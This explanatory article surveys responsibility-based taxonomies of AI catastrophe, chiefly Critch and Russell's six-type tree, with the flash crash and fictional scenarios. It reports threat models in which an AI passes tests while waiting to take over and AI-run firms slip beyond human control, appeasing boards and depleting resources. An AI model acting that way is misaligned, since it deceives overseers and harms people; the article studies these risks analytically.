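# Classifying AI catastrophes by who is responsible

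## What does it mean to sort AI catastrophes by who is responsible?

Researchers usually sort large-scale harms from artificial intelligence by technical cause, such as a system pursuing the wrong goal or a criminal getting hold of it. A smaller body of work sorts the same harms by responsibility, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were acting together, and what they expected or intended. *TASRA*, a 2023 paper by Berkeley computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, presents the main scheme of this kind, a decision tree with six types of harm.

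The Therac-25 accidents predate modern AI and were far smaller than a catastrophe, but they show the difference between explaining a mechanism and assigning responsibility. Over two years in the 1980s, this computer-controlled radiation machine massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. An engineer explaining the mechanism would point to software errors and a bad interface. The machine gave so many cryptic error messages that one operator had got used to ignoring them and missed the signs of an overdose. Someone asking who is answerable would point to the people who tested the software too little, exaggerated its reliability, or failed to follow up reports of accidents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's analysis of the accidents concluded that it is hard to blame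 a single person, because each failing might have killed nobody without the others.

Both descriptions are true. The engineer's helps with repairing the machine, while the other helps a regulator or a bereaved family work out whom to question and why, in this case, there is no simple answer.

### The basic terms

Critch and Russell call a harm societal-scale when it affects a whole society or one of its main systems, such as the financial system or the global supply chain. Harm to individuals also counts once it is "sufficiently widespread", which leaves the boundary to judgement. The harm from the Therac-25 overdoses was far too limited to qualify, wherever the boundary is drawn.

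Most research on harm at this scale has concerned misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not want. Critch and Russell accept that misalignment is a problem but argue that harm can also come from several systems interacting, or from people misusing a system that does exactly what they tell it. Mechanism-based schemes sort AI risks by how the harm comes about, typically under headings such as misalignment, misuse and accident. Other lists sort risks by the kind of damage. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used list of this kind from the AI company DeepMind. Its six groups include misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. A heading like "misinformation" doesn't show whether a government, a careless company or nobody in particular produced it.

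A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. Philosophers disagree about the details, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts include three conditions: the person's actions helped cause the outcome, the person could have known what might follow, and the person was free to act differently.

The party accountable for an outcome must answer for it by explaining it, repairing it or accepting a penalty. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability as a relation between an actor and a "forum", a person or body entitled to question the actor, judge the answers and perhaps impose sanctions. A court, a journalist or a parliamentary committee can be a forum. The accountable party need not be the culprit. For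 example, a corporate officer who never touched the code may have to answer for a product solely because of their position.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for or remedy a harm. It often follows blame, but under strict liability a company owes compensation even if nobody has shown it did anything wrong. Someone can also be to blame without being liable. For example, Cooper and colleagues note that the law does not yet recognise some of the harms people associate with AI, such as manipulation.

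These distinctions show that Critch and Russell use the term "accountability" loosely. They describe their taxonomy as based on accountability, but they ask whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. Those are mostly questions about moral responsibility. None of them is about who is entitled to demand an answer, or what happens if nobody gives one.

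### Many hands

The worry that responsibility can get lost among contributors is older than the worry about AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called it "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. The usual responses are to blame the person at the top of the hierarchy or the whole body collectively. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official individually, by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

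Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, later worked these tests out for large organisations. Ordinarily, an act counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In an organisation, this lets people excuse themselves by saying, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, and no one is responsible. Thompson therefore still counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other act been sufficient to bring it about. A company that builds a risky AI system because a rival would otherwise build it is offering the same excuse, and the same reply applies.

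Whether investigators can identify who is responsible also depends on how they describe the harm. Thompson's example is the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. There may be no individual who strictly caused the "environmental harm", but investigators have a better chance of identifying individuals who caused "the failure to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well". An oil executive may have contributed less to the disaster than the managers and workers on the rig, but still be among its most important causes if the executive's failures were a dereliction of duty.

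Thompson thinks investigators could go much further in this direction than they usually do. He argues that the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 left later decision makers with an inadequate guide because it deliberately avoided blaming individuals. But he concedes that even after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the disaster can still be larger than the sum of what those people did wrong. Better investigation won't close that gap, which probably grows with the scale of the harm.

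### Barriers around the computer

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing. Nissenbaum feared that as societies came to depend on computers, there would be more and more harms that nobody took responsibility for, sometimes because people were really unsure who was responsible and sometimes because they were avoiding blame. On the account Nissenbaum adopted, a person is to blame for a harm only if they caused it and their action was faulty. Nissenbaum described four barriers that make it harder to tell whether these conditions are met, or that let people who are to blame escape the consequences. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restated the barriers for machine learning.

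Many hands is the first barrier on Nissenbaum's list. Companies build software in teams, use parts that other companies wrote, and run it on hardware from yet another source. Machine learning adds more hands, because developers often start from a model that another firm has already trained, which is itself the work of many people. "Bugs" are a barrier because programmers treat errors as unavoidable in any large system. But as debugging tools improve, leaving in an error that was once unavoidable becomes negligent. Another barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat, which happens when people find a mechanical cause and stop looking for a human one. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet is part of the cause but has no intentions. The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software firms claim strong property rights over their products but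 use the licence to disclaim responsibility for what those products do.

The Therac-25 is a common example, and Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, uses it to explain the four barriers. Cooper and colleagues offer a case closer to current AI, a system that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. When it misses a tumour, its developers can say that some errors were expected and that the system is performing as promised. If its accuracy later drops, they can call the drop a bug. Either way, the patient may be given an excuse. Cooper and colleagues respond that people made the decisions that produced the error rate and decided that it was good enough.

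### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias made the stronger claim that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. The operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying what the machine will do. The same holds for a candle, although it needs no printed manual. If the owner burns the house down with it, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

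A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules while it runs. Matthias imagines an elevator system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower, and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. No user gave a wrong command. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Better engineering could not remove all such errors, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that blaming the user or the manufacturer would be unjust. Society will not give up such machines, so it must find a way to deal with this gap in its morals and laws.

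The size of the gap depends on what counts as foreseeing a harm. Matthias allows, in a footnote, that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers. But he rejects statistics as an answer, because even if 97% of elevators run close to their best, any one of them could still make an error. Thompson asks more of people in charge. He argues that an executive who should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable cannot plead ignorance of the particular mistake. By that standard, a firm that sells a machine knowing it will sometimes err bears considerable responsibility, and Matthias's suggestion that some errors are the machine's and not its designer's starts to look like the scapegoating of computers that Nissenbaum describes.

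Thompson's standard seems better for harms whose general kind is familiar, as in the elevator and cancer detector cases. It applies less well to a kind of failure that nobody had reason to expect, and Matthias's argument is still fairly persuasive there.

Researchers use "diffusion of responsibility" in two senses, which causes confusion. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) use "responsibility gap" for cases where no single agent is responsible for a bad outcome, and "diffusion" for cases where several agents are. They regard both as obstacles to accountability, diffusion because each responsible agent can blame another. Critch and Russell use "diffusion of responsibility" for cases where many parties contributed to a harm and none is primarily accountable for it.

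### Yampolskiy's table and what it leaves out

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), is the direct forerunner of Critch and Russell's scheme. It classifies the ways an AI system could become dangerous by crossing four causes with two timings, before and after deployment, which gives eight cells. Three of the causes lie outside the system: somebody made it dangerous on purpose, somebody made a mistake, or something in the environment interfered. The fourth, "independently", covers changes that the system makes to itself. The examples below are Yampolskiy's, and some are much more speculative than others.

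| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer or tester sabotages the software | Hackers reverse the goal of a system meant to cure cancer, so that it maximises cases |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that do not match human values | A user issues a badly thought-out command |
| Environment | People extract a complete AI from an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips a bit that kept the system friendly |
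| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | A system passes every test for years while waiting to take over |

Yampolskiy considered deliberate malice the most important danger because a malicious designer can also build in every other kind of fault. According to Rao and colleagues, the MIT AI Risk Repository, which compiles 967 risks from 43 earlier frameworks, adapted one of its two taxonomies from Yampolskiy's scheme.

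The table already sorts partly by responsibility, because the distinction between purpose and mistake depends on the state of mind of the people involved. Critch and Russell object that it leaves out some possible cases, because it presumes that the creators of an AI system share a single intention. When several systems interact, and different makers built them for different ends, there may be no "creator's intent" to find. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between trading programs from various companies caused the US stock market to lose over a trillion dollars in value within minutes. If each program did what its own makers wanted, then nobody caused the crash on purpose, and it is hard to say whose mistake it was.

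The objection is sound, though a little unfair to Yampolskiy. Critch and Russell's summary of his table mentions purpose, mistake and environment but omits the fourth cause, where Yampolskiy remarks that groups of AI systems may become dangerous even if each member is safe. He had therefore noticed the kind of case they have in mind. But he classified it among dangers that arise inside AI systems, a category that includes no human maker, so the table doesn't show who should answer for such a harm.

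Critch and Russell also argue that a taxonomy is useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. Sorting AI harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but do neither. By that test, the gap in Yampolskiy's table matters because it omits a real risk that needs a different remedy. A prosecutor can pursue a saboteur, but when the systems of many firms do harm together, Critch and Russell think that all the parties need new norms of behaviour and that regulators need the foresight to set them in time.

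## How does the six-type decision tree work?

The decision tree starts from a societal-scale harm that AI technology has caused or might cause. Critch and Russell ask up to five yes-or-no questions about the creators, meaning the people or organizations that built the technology. A "no" settles the type, while a "yes" leads to the next question.

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
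2. Did the creators expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference.
5. Are they mainly state actors, working on behalf of a government body? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

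The creators meet the threshold for intent if they meant the AI to harm someone, even if they didn't want all the harm that followed. An army that builds drones to kill enemy soldiers meets it even if the army never wanted the wider war that the drones led to. A private contractor counts as a state actor if it works for a government. "Criminal" then has to cover everyone else who means harm, whether or not what they do is illegal.

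The question about risk is less clear. Creators who put the chance of disaster at one in twenty might well agree that they expected a substantial risk, although they didn't expect the disaster itself. For them, a literal reading of the question leads on towards Type 4, but Critch and Russell label that branch "harm anticipated", which doesn't quite describe these creators.

The word "creators" is ambiguous when somebody alters another person's system. One example of Type 5 is delivery-drone software that someone adapts to deliver explosives. The firm that wrote the software meant no harm, so if the firm is the creator, the answers can't lead to Type 5. They might lead to Type 2, where Critch and Russell list the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype. The drone case is Type 5 only if whoever altered the software counts as the creator of the altered version. That is probably the intended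 reading, since the discussion of Type 5 is mostly about people who modify AI systems to do harm.

### One harm, six types

Suppose a company releases an AI tutor for schoolchildren. The tutor offers a hint as soon as a pupil hesitates, and pupils like it. Six years later, most of the country's sixteen-year-olds cannot follow a long text or finish a calculation without help, and hospitals and engineering firms cannot find recruits. The harm is the same in each version of the story below, but the type of catastrophe changes.

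In one version, the company is one of forty that sell nearly identical tutors, all adapted from the same free model. No tutor reaches more than a few per cent of pupils in any subject, but most pupils use several. No unified group is primarily accountable, so the harm is Type 1.

Now suppose a single company built the tutor as a free homework helper for a dozen village schools. It expected the program to stay there, but teachers passed it on until the whole country was using it. The harm is then Type 2. If the company had planned from the start to put the tutor in every school, and believed it would raise standards, the harm would be Type 3. Perhaps its trials measured how well pupils did with the tutor but never how well they did without it.

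Suppose instead that the company did run that test and found that pupils did much worse once the tutor was switched off. It released the tutor anyway because subscriptions were selling well, though nobody there wanted any child to do badly. This is Type 4. If the founders belong to an extremist movement and designed the hints to cripple the country's schools, it is Type 5. If they designed them that way on the orders of a hostile government, it is Type 6.

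The program could be identical in Types 2 to 6, so an engineer with full access to the code, but not to the company's records, might be unable to tell these types apart. An investigator would need test reports, meeting minutes, private messages and contracts.

The five questions are about the creators rather than how the technology works. Those about impact, risk and intent concern the creators' state of mind, while the other two concern how they were organised and whom they worked for. Critch and Russell don't say when to judge the creators' state of mind, which can change. If a company releases the tutor in good faith, learns in the third year what it does to pupils and keeps selling it, the harm from then on looks like Type 4. Critch and Russell similarly remark that employees may notice a Type 2 or Type 3 risk and still find it hard to change a profitable strategy. It therefore seems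 best to ask the questions again at each major decision, such as whether to release a product, expand it or keep it on sale.

### What the tree borrows from fault tree analysis

Critch and Russell modelled their tree on fault tree analysis, which engineers in US missile and aerospace programmes developed in the early 1960s. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) explain the method in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*. An analyst picks one undesired event, such as the failure of a main engine, as the "top event" and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Logic gates join the faults. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if any event below it does.

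For example, suppose a device D fails if part A fails and at least one of parts B and C also fails. Engineers write this as D = A·(B + C), where the dot means "and" and the plus sign means "or". Multiplying out gives A·B + A·C, so the smallest combinations of faults that make the device fail are A with B and A with C. If each part independently fails 1 time in 100, each combination occurs 1 time in 10,000, and the device fails about 2 times in 10,000. Part A is in both combinations, so it is the natural part to strengthen.

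The root of the six-type tree is the condition to avoid, and if the branches at every fork cover all the possibilities, the end points do too. Critch and Russell borrow only this principle from fault tree analysis. Their tree has no gates, combinations of faults or probabilities.

The six-type tree is shaped more like an event tree than a fault tree, both of which nuclear engineers use. An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a company releasing, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can write convincing phishing schemes. The analyst then follows yes-or-no forks, such as whether anyone adapts the model for cyberattacks. The six-type tree also has yes-or-no forks, but its questions don't follow the order of events.

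Critch and Russell overstate fault tree analysis a little when they describe it as a way for engineers to make sure they have covered all possible failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the faults in a fault tree are "not exhaustive", because the analyst includes only those that seem realistic. Someone listing the ways an engine can fail may overlook one. The six-type tree avoids this problem because its forks are yes-or-no questions about the creators, which people can answer without thinking of every way AI could harm a society. This is useful for AI because researchers often dispute even the structure of catastrophic scenarios, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

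### Why every case lands somewhere

The tree is exhaustive because answering its five questions in order assigns a type to any societal-scale harm from AI. The first "no" determines the type, from 1 to 5, and if every answer is "yes", the harm is Type 6. Each harm gets only one type because a list of answers can have only one first "no".

Classifications of AI risk rarely cover the whole subject without overlapping categories. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) found that many are broad but have categories that overlap, while others are compact but leave things out. The categories in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) can overlap, but each scenario goes into the first one that fits.

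The six-type tree is neat, but it discards information. Five independent yes-or-no questions would have 32 possible sets of answers. Sixteen of those begin with a "no" and so fall under Type 1. Eight fall under Type 2, four under Type 3, two under Type 4, and one each under Types 5 and 6. Some of the 32 sets make little sense in practice, but the tree still groups very different creators together.

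Suppose someone builds an AI program to wreck a single rival's computers, and it spreads until it has shut down a country's banks. The creator meant harm but didn't expect a major impact on society, so the case is Type 2, the same type as one in which well-meaning researchers' prototype gets out of the laboratory. Or suppose hundreds of unconnected fraudsters each build their own scam program, and together they destroy public trust in online payments. That is Type 1, although every one of them meant harm. The tree classifies both cases before it reaches the question about intent, even though intent would matter to a prosecutor.

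The proof that every harm has a type also assumes that each question has a definite answer. But "primarily", "major" and "substantial" have no fixed thresholds, so two people who agree on all the facts may still assign the same harm to different types.

### Why diffusion comes first

Questions about what "the creators" expected make sense only if the creators shared an expectation. In the version of the tutoring story with forty companies, some may have hoped to transform education while others wanted only a small share of the market, so the question of whether "the creators" expected a major impact would have no true answer. Critch and Russell therefore remove such cases before asking about anyone's state of mind. They describe Type 1 as a hedge in case Types 2 to 6 don't cover everything. Type 1 also fills the gap they saw in Yampolskiy's table.

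Slattery and colleagues handled awkward cases differently in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which has grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. They classify each risk by who or what caused it, whether it was intentional and when it arises, with "other" as an option for each. About a fifth of the risks they classified have "other" as the cause, and 30% have it for intent. This option keeps the scheme complete, but it groups risks that arise between people and AI systems with risks that were described vaguely. Type 1 is more informative than "other" because no unified group is primarily accountable in any of its cases.

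The tree may also draw attention to the neglected risks of several AI systems interacting. Highlighting these risks was one of Critch and Russell's main aims, and Slattery and colleagues found that only 7% of the frameworks covered them.

The hedge is incomplete, however, because a company can be primarily accountable for a product while its staff disagree about what the product will do. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how teams and levels of management inside a single organisation can dilute accountability until no one can be identified as answerable. The tree nevertheless treats a company as one creator with one set of expectations. If the tutoring company's researchers predicted the damage but its directors never opened their report, it is unclear whose expectation counts. The harm is Type 3 if the directors' expectation counts and Type 4 if the researchers' does, which matters a great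 deal to anyone deciding how much to blame the company.

### From types to remedies

When Critch and Russell's paper came out, Critch expressed hope on the AI Alignment Forum, an online discussion site, that it would make the case for "logically exhaustive arguments" as a way to identify risks. But the paper's example of prime-numbered days shows that a taxonomy can be exhaustive without being useful.

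Critch and Russell think responsibility is a better basis for classification because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work. The best support for this view is that they recommend different remedies for different types.

| Type | State of mind of the creators | Main remedies that Critch and Russell propose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single group whose state of mind settles the matter | Regulation of algorithms along the lines of food and drugs; institutions that watch how algorithms interact worldwide; a new discipline to study those interactions |
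| 2. Bigger than expected | Expected no major impact | Professional standards; AI systems that predict and limit their own impact and take account of how many copies are running |
| 3. Worse than expected | Expected a major impact but no substantial risk | AI systems that learn what people want while remaining uncertain about it; methods for serving many people with many systems |
| 4. Willful indifference | Expected a substantial risk but did not intend harm | Industry norms that companies cannot ignore; outside audits; AI systems whose decisions people can understand |
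| 5. Criminal weaponization | Intended harm, not on behalf of a state | Software that criminals cannot easily take apart and alter |
| 6. State weaponization | Intended harm on behalf of a state | Refusal to help design lethal autonomous weapons; AI tools for mediation; ways for rivals to share control of powerful systems |

In Types 2 and 3, the creators might have acted differently if they had known more, so many remedies are technical. The village homework helper might have done less damage if it had behaved more cautiously once half the country was using it. The company that hoped to raise standards needed a way to tell whether pupils were benefiting from the tutor or merely using it a lot.

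In Type 4, the company already had the test results and ignored them, so better information would not have helped. Critch and Russell therefore look for ways to put outside pressure on the company. They still want technical work on making AI systems understandable, but mainly so that an auditor can find out what a system is doing and the company cannot plausibly claim not to know.

The remedy for Type 5 fits the questions less well, because it is for developers who don't intend harm, while the question is about creators who do. Critch and Russell propose "obfuscation", which means scrambling a program so that it works as before but nobody can easily take it apart and remove its safety checks. They admit that the more rigorous methods were too inefficient for practical use when they wrote. Obfuscation might stop a criminal from altering an honest company's drone software. It would not stop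 the extremists in the tutoring story, who wrote the program themselves and would have no reason to put in a safety check.

Critch and Russell add that the same tools could keep AI weapons from states without strong AI laboratories, since an attacker's technical skill matters more here than whether it is a government. For more capable states, they suggest using AI to reduce the incentives for war, such as by helping governments negotiate, though they concede this may be unlikely to work.

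A regulator must choose a remedy before it knows the type. When the tutor first goes on sale, the regulator would see a popular product and a company that promises better schools whether the case was Type 3, Type 4 or even Type 5. Requiring pupils to be tested without the tutor would be sensible in all three cases. It would inform an honest company, leave an indifferent one with less excuse, and give investigators some chance of catching a malicious one.

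## How can a catastrophe happen with no one primarily responsible?

Critch and Russell give one real example of diffused responsibility, the flash crash of May 6, 2010. US regulators at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint report on it that autumn. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the report.

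### How the flash crash unfolded

Investors were already nervous that day because of the European debt crisis. The main US share indices had fallen by more than 4% when they dropped another 5% or 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and it had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

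The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, whose programs trade quickly and avoid holding much at once. They soon started reselling what they had bought, often to one another. In one stretch of about 14 seconds, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This reselling raised the trading volume, and the fund's program responded to higher volume by selling faster. Meanwhile, other firms bought the cheap E-Minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

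At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. But many firms' programs had paused because prices had moved so far, and their staff had to decide whether to resume trading. Some feared a disaster had happened that they hadn't heard about yet. Many firms withdrew. For some shares, the only remaining offers were placeholders at absurd prices, so trades went through at one cent or at $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades.

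The regulators observed that one firm's withdrawal might not have mattered much, but that a crisis can develop when many firms withdraw at once. Each firm had a sensible reason to stop trading, and none could see how many others were doing the same.

### Was anyone to blame?

In *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement that accompanied the report, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that "there was no one culprit". Many people still blamed the asset manager Waddell & Reed for the large sale. The regulators didn't name the seller, and Waddell & Reed said it had not intentionally disrupted the market.

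According to the regulators, long-term sellers of the E-Mini sold about 30,000 more contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 than long-term buyers bought. The fund's program sold about 35,000 in that time, enough to account for the whole imbalance, although other traders would have behaved differently without the sale. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, pointed out that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while it was under way. But much of that volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth, which weakens this defence.

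The high-frequency traders are harder to blame. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compares E-Mini transactions on the day with those of the previous three days and finds that the relationship between these traders' holdings and price changes stayed the same as prices collapsed. Together with slower middlemen, the high-frequency traders never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Their programs traded as they did every day, without malfunctioning, and this was harmless until too few other buyers remained.

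One participant, the London trader Navinder Sarao, did commit a crime called "spoofing": he misled others about supply and demand by placing orders he intended to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), one of his programs ran for over four hours on the day of the crash, and its orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders waiting on the exchange. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest fall began. He admitted contributing to the imbalance between sell and buy orders. A court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), a judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention.

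Responsibility can be diffuse even when some parties are guilty. Sarao acted dishonestly and the fund was arguably careless, but neither seems primarily accountable for the crash, so Type 1 still looks like the right classification. Sarao manipulated the same market on at least eleven other days without a comparable collapse. The fund's program did so much damage only because the market was already fragile and other programs amplified its effects.

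It is less clear that the crash was a catastrophe. It hit one of society's main systems, but the Dow Jones index recovered from a drop of nearly 1,000 points to close down 348. Critch and Russell treat the crash as a warning because people might not always be able to reverse the damage.

### The arrest-prediction loop

Critch and Russell also tell two fictional stories about diffused responsibility. In the first, the harm is slower and can't be reversed by cancelling trades. Scientists release a free program that answers questions about people, using data that is public or for sale, such as CVs, social media posts and shopping records. Employers start asking it whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Courts and regulators try to ban the program on privacy grounds but struggle to make a case against the use of public information.

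Innocent people who resemble past offenders now have trouble finding work, and some steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same program to decide whom to investigate. Because unemployment predicts property crime, the program directs officers to unemployed people, and the officers make more arrests. People discuss the arrests on social media, which raises the program's estimate of how likely the same individuals are to be arrested again and further reduces their chances of getting a job.

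Part of this loop would work even if nobody committed any extra crimes. Suppose 5% of people in each of two groups steal something in a given year, and the police normally catch one thief in five. If they watch one group closely enough to catch two in five, they will arrest 2% of that group and 1% of the other. A program that rates the closely watched group as twice as likely to be arrested will then be right, and an employer who checked its past predictions would find nothing wrong.

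Everyone in the story has an ordinary motive. The employers want reliable staff, the police follow leads, and the scientists have published a general tool. Critch and Russell cite research on the link between unemployment and crime, but they present the whole loop only as fiction.

The story doesn't clearly belong under Type 1. The scientists might count as a unified group accountable for creating the program, and if they expected no major impact, the harm would be Type 2. Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as cases where nobody is uniquely accountable for a technology's "creation or use", but the question in their tree mentions only its creation. The broader description fits the story better, since most of the harm comes from how employers and the police use the program.

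### The production web

In the arrest story, part of the population loses economic and legal power. Critch and Russell think the same could happen to all of humanity, and their second story describes one way it could.

Competing technology companies sell "management assistants", AI tools that recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the tools can do almost all of their job, and soon AI and robots can do nearly any job faster and more cheaply than people. At first, goods get cheaper, the average quality of life improves in almost every country, and many workers who lose their jobs receive generous payments. But companies that insist on keeping human staff can't match their rivals' prices, and eventually almost every company has either automated fully or closed.

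Critch and Russell describe a scenario in which automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another. Together these firms can make everything they need, and Critch and Russell call the group a "production web". The companies pursue a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their AI systems learned by imitating human business leaders. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and even their boards aren't sure whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. Humanity may fail to act at all. If it does act, it must choose between a shutdown that could bring decades of hardship and a fight it may lose.

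Critch and Russell summarise the argument in four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is helping its users.
2. Competition leads institutions to hand control to AI, because automated firms work faster and prefer to deal with other automated firms.
3. People fail to agree on when and how much to slow down.
4. Once the web can sustain itself, its companies have no economic incentive to protect people, and they become harmful.

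The spread of helpful AI is the easiest part to accept. It also explains why responsibility is divided among so many people, since buying the software is reasonable early on and few people have grounds to object.

Competition is a strong explanation for why firms automate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds several pressures to those in the story. Companies can copy an AI worker, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay payroll contributions and obey safety rules for human workers, but have few equivalent obligations for AI. People also have less reason to train for a job they expect to disappear, which makes automating it still more attractive.

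But speed and cost don't explain why firms would stop needing human customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so companies that lost those customers would need other buyers. In the story, the companies buy from each other in order to grow. A mining company can keep buying robots to dig up more ore, and sell the ore to the company that makes the robots. Human shareholders would presumably object if this growth never paid them anything. The companies could therefore keep trading this way only if their owners lost control too, and Critch and Russell's summary doesn't list that as a separate step.

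Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think owners could lose control. AI labour may be too fast and complex for anyone to supervise, and wealth doesn't guarantee lasting power. They cite an argument that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This makes it plausible that owners would lose control, but a shareholder with a legal right to replace the board has a more direct remedy than an aristocrat had against a factory owner.

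Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could also prevent this feedback loop by requiring human approval of important decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, or taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work. But they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts the rules alone may fall behind others.

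The most doubtful step is the failure to agree. Critch and Russell support it by pointing to the oil and tobacco industries, which people built and then found hard to regulate, partly because the companies interfered with regulation. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else, and so end up protecting the trees. The industrial examples show that companies can delay collective action for a long time, but not that they can prevent it permanently. Critch and Russell say only that tobacco was hard to regulate "for many years".

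The flash crash is a partial counterexample. The exchange's safeguard stopped trading within minutes, and regulators introduced new safeguards within weeks. But everyone could see the prices collapsing, and a five-second pause did almost no harm. In the production web story, the harm arrives gradually and a shutdown could cause famine. Agreement would be much easier before people came to depend on the web, but the evidence of danger would also be weakest then.

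The last step depends on the goals of the companies' AI systems. A company with no economic reason to protect people might still do so because the law requires it or because its systems aim to. In the story, enforcement has failed and the systems have learned only their managers' business goals. The story therefore includes a form of misalignment, although each system may have begun by doing roughly what its buyer wanted. Indifference to people is enough to cause harm if the companies need the same land and water that people do.

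### Gradual disempowerment and a sceptic's reply

Kulveit and colleagues present the production web as an earlier description of the risk they call gradual disempowerment. Their account is broader and doesn't require a closed loop of companies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and cooperation, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. As AI replaces human work, both kinds of influence weaken.

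A government that relies on income tax needs productive citizens, while one that lives on oil revenue needs them less and tends to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues think that revenue from AI could have a similar effect. Governments also rely on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, whereas automated forces might not.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one institution tries to correct another, it can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if a state taxes AI companies and pays its unemployed citizens an income, it solves an economic problem but makes those citizens dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their wealth to influence the state, as the tobacco industry did.

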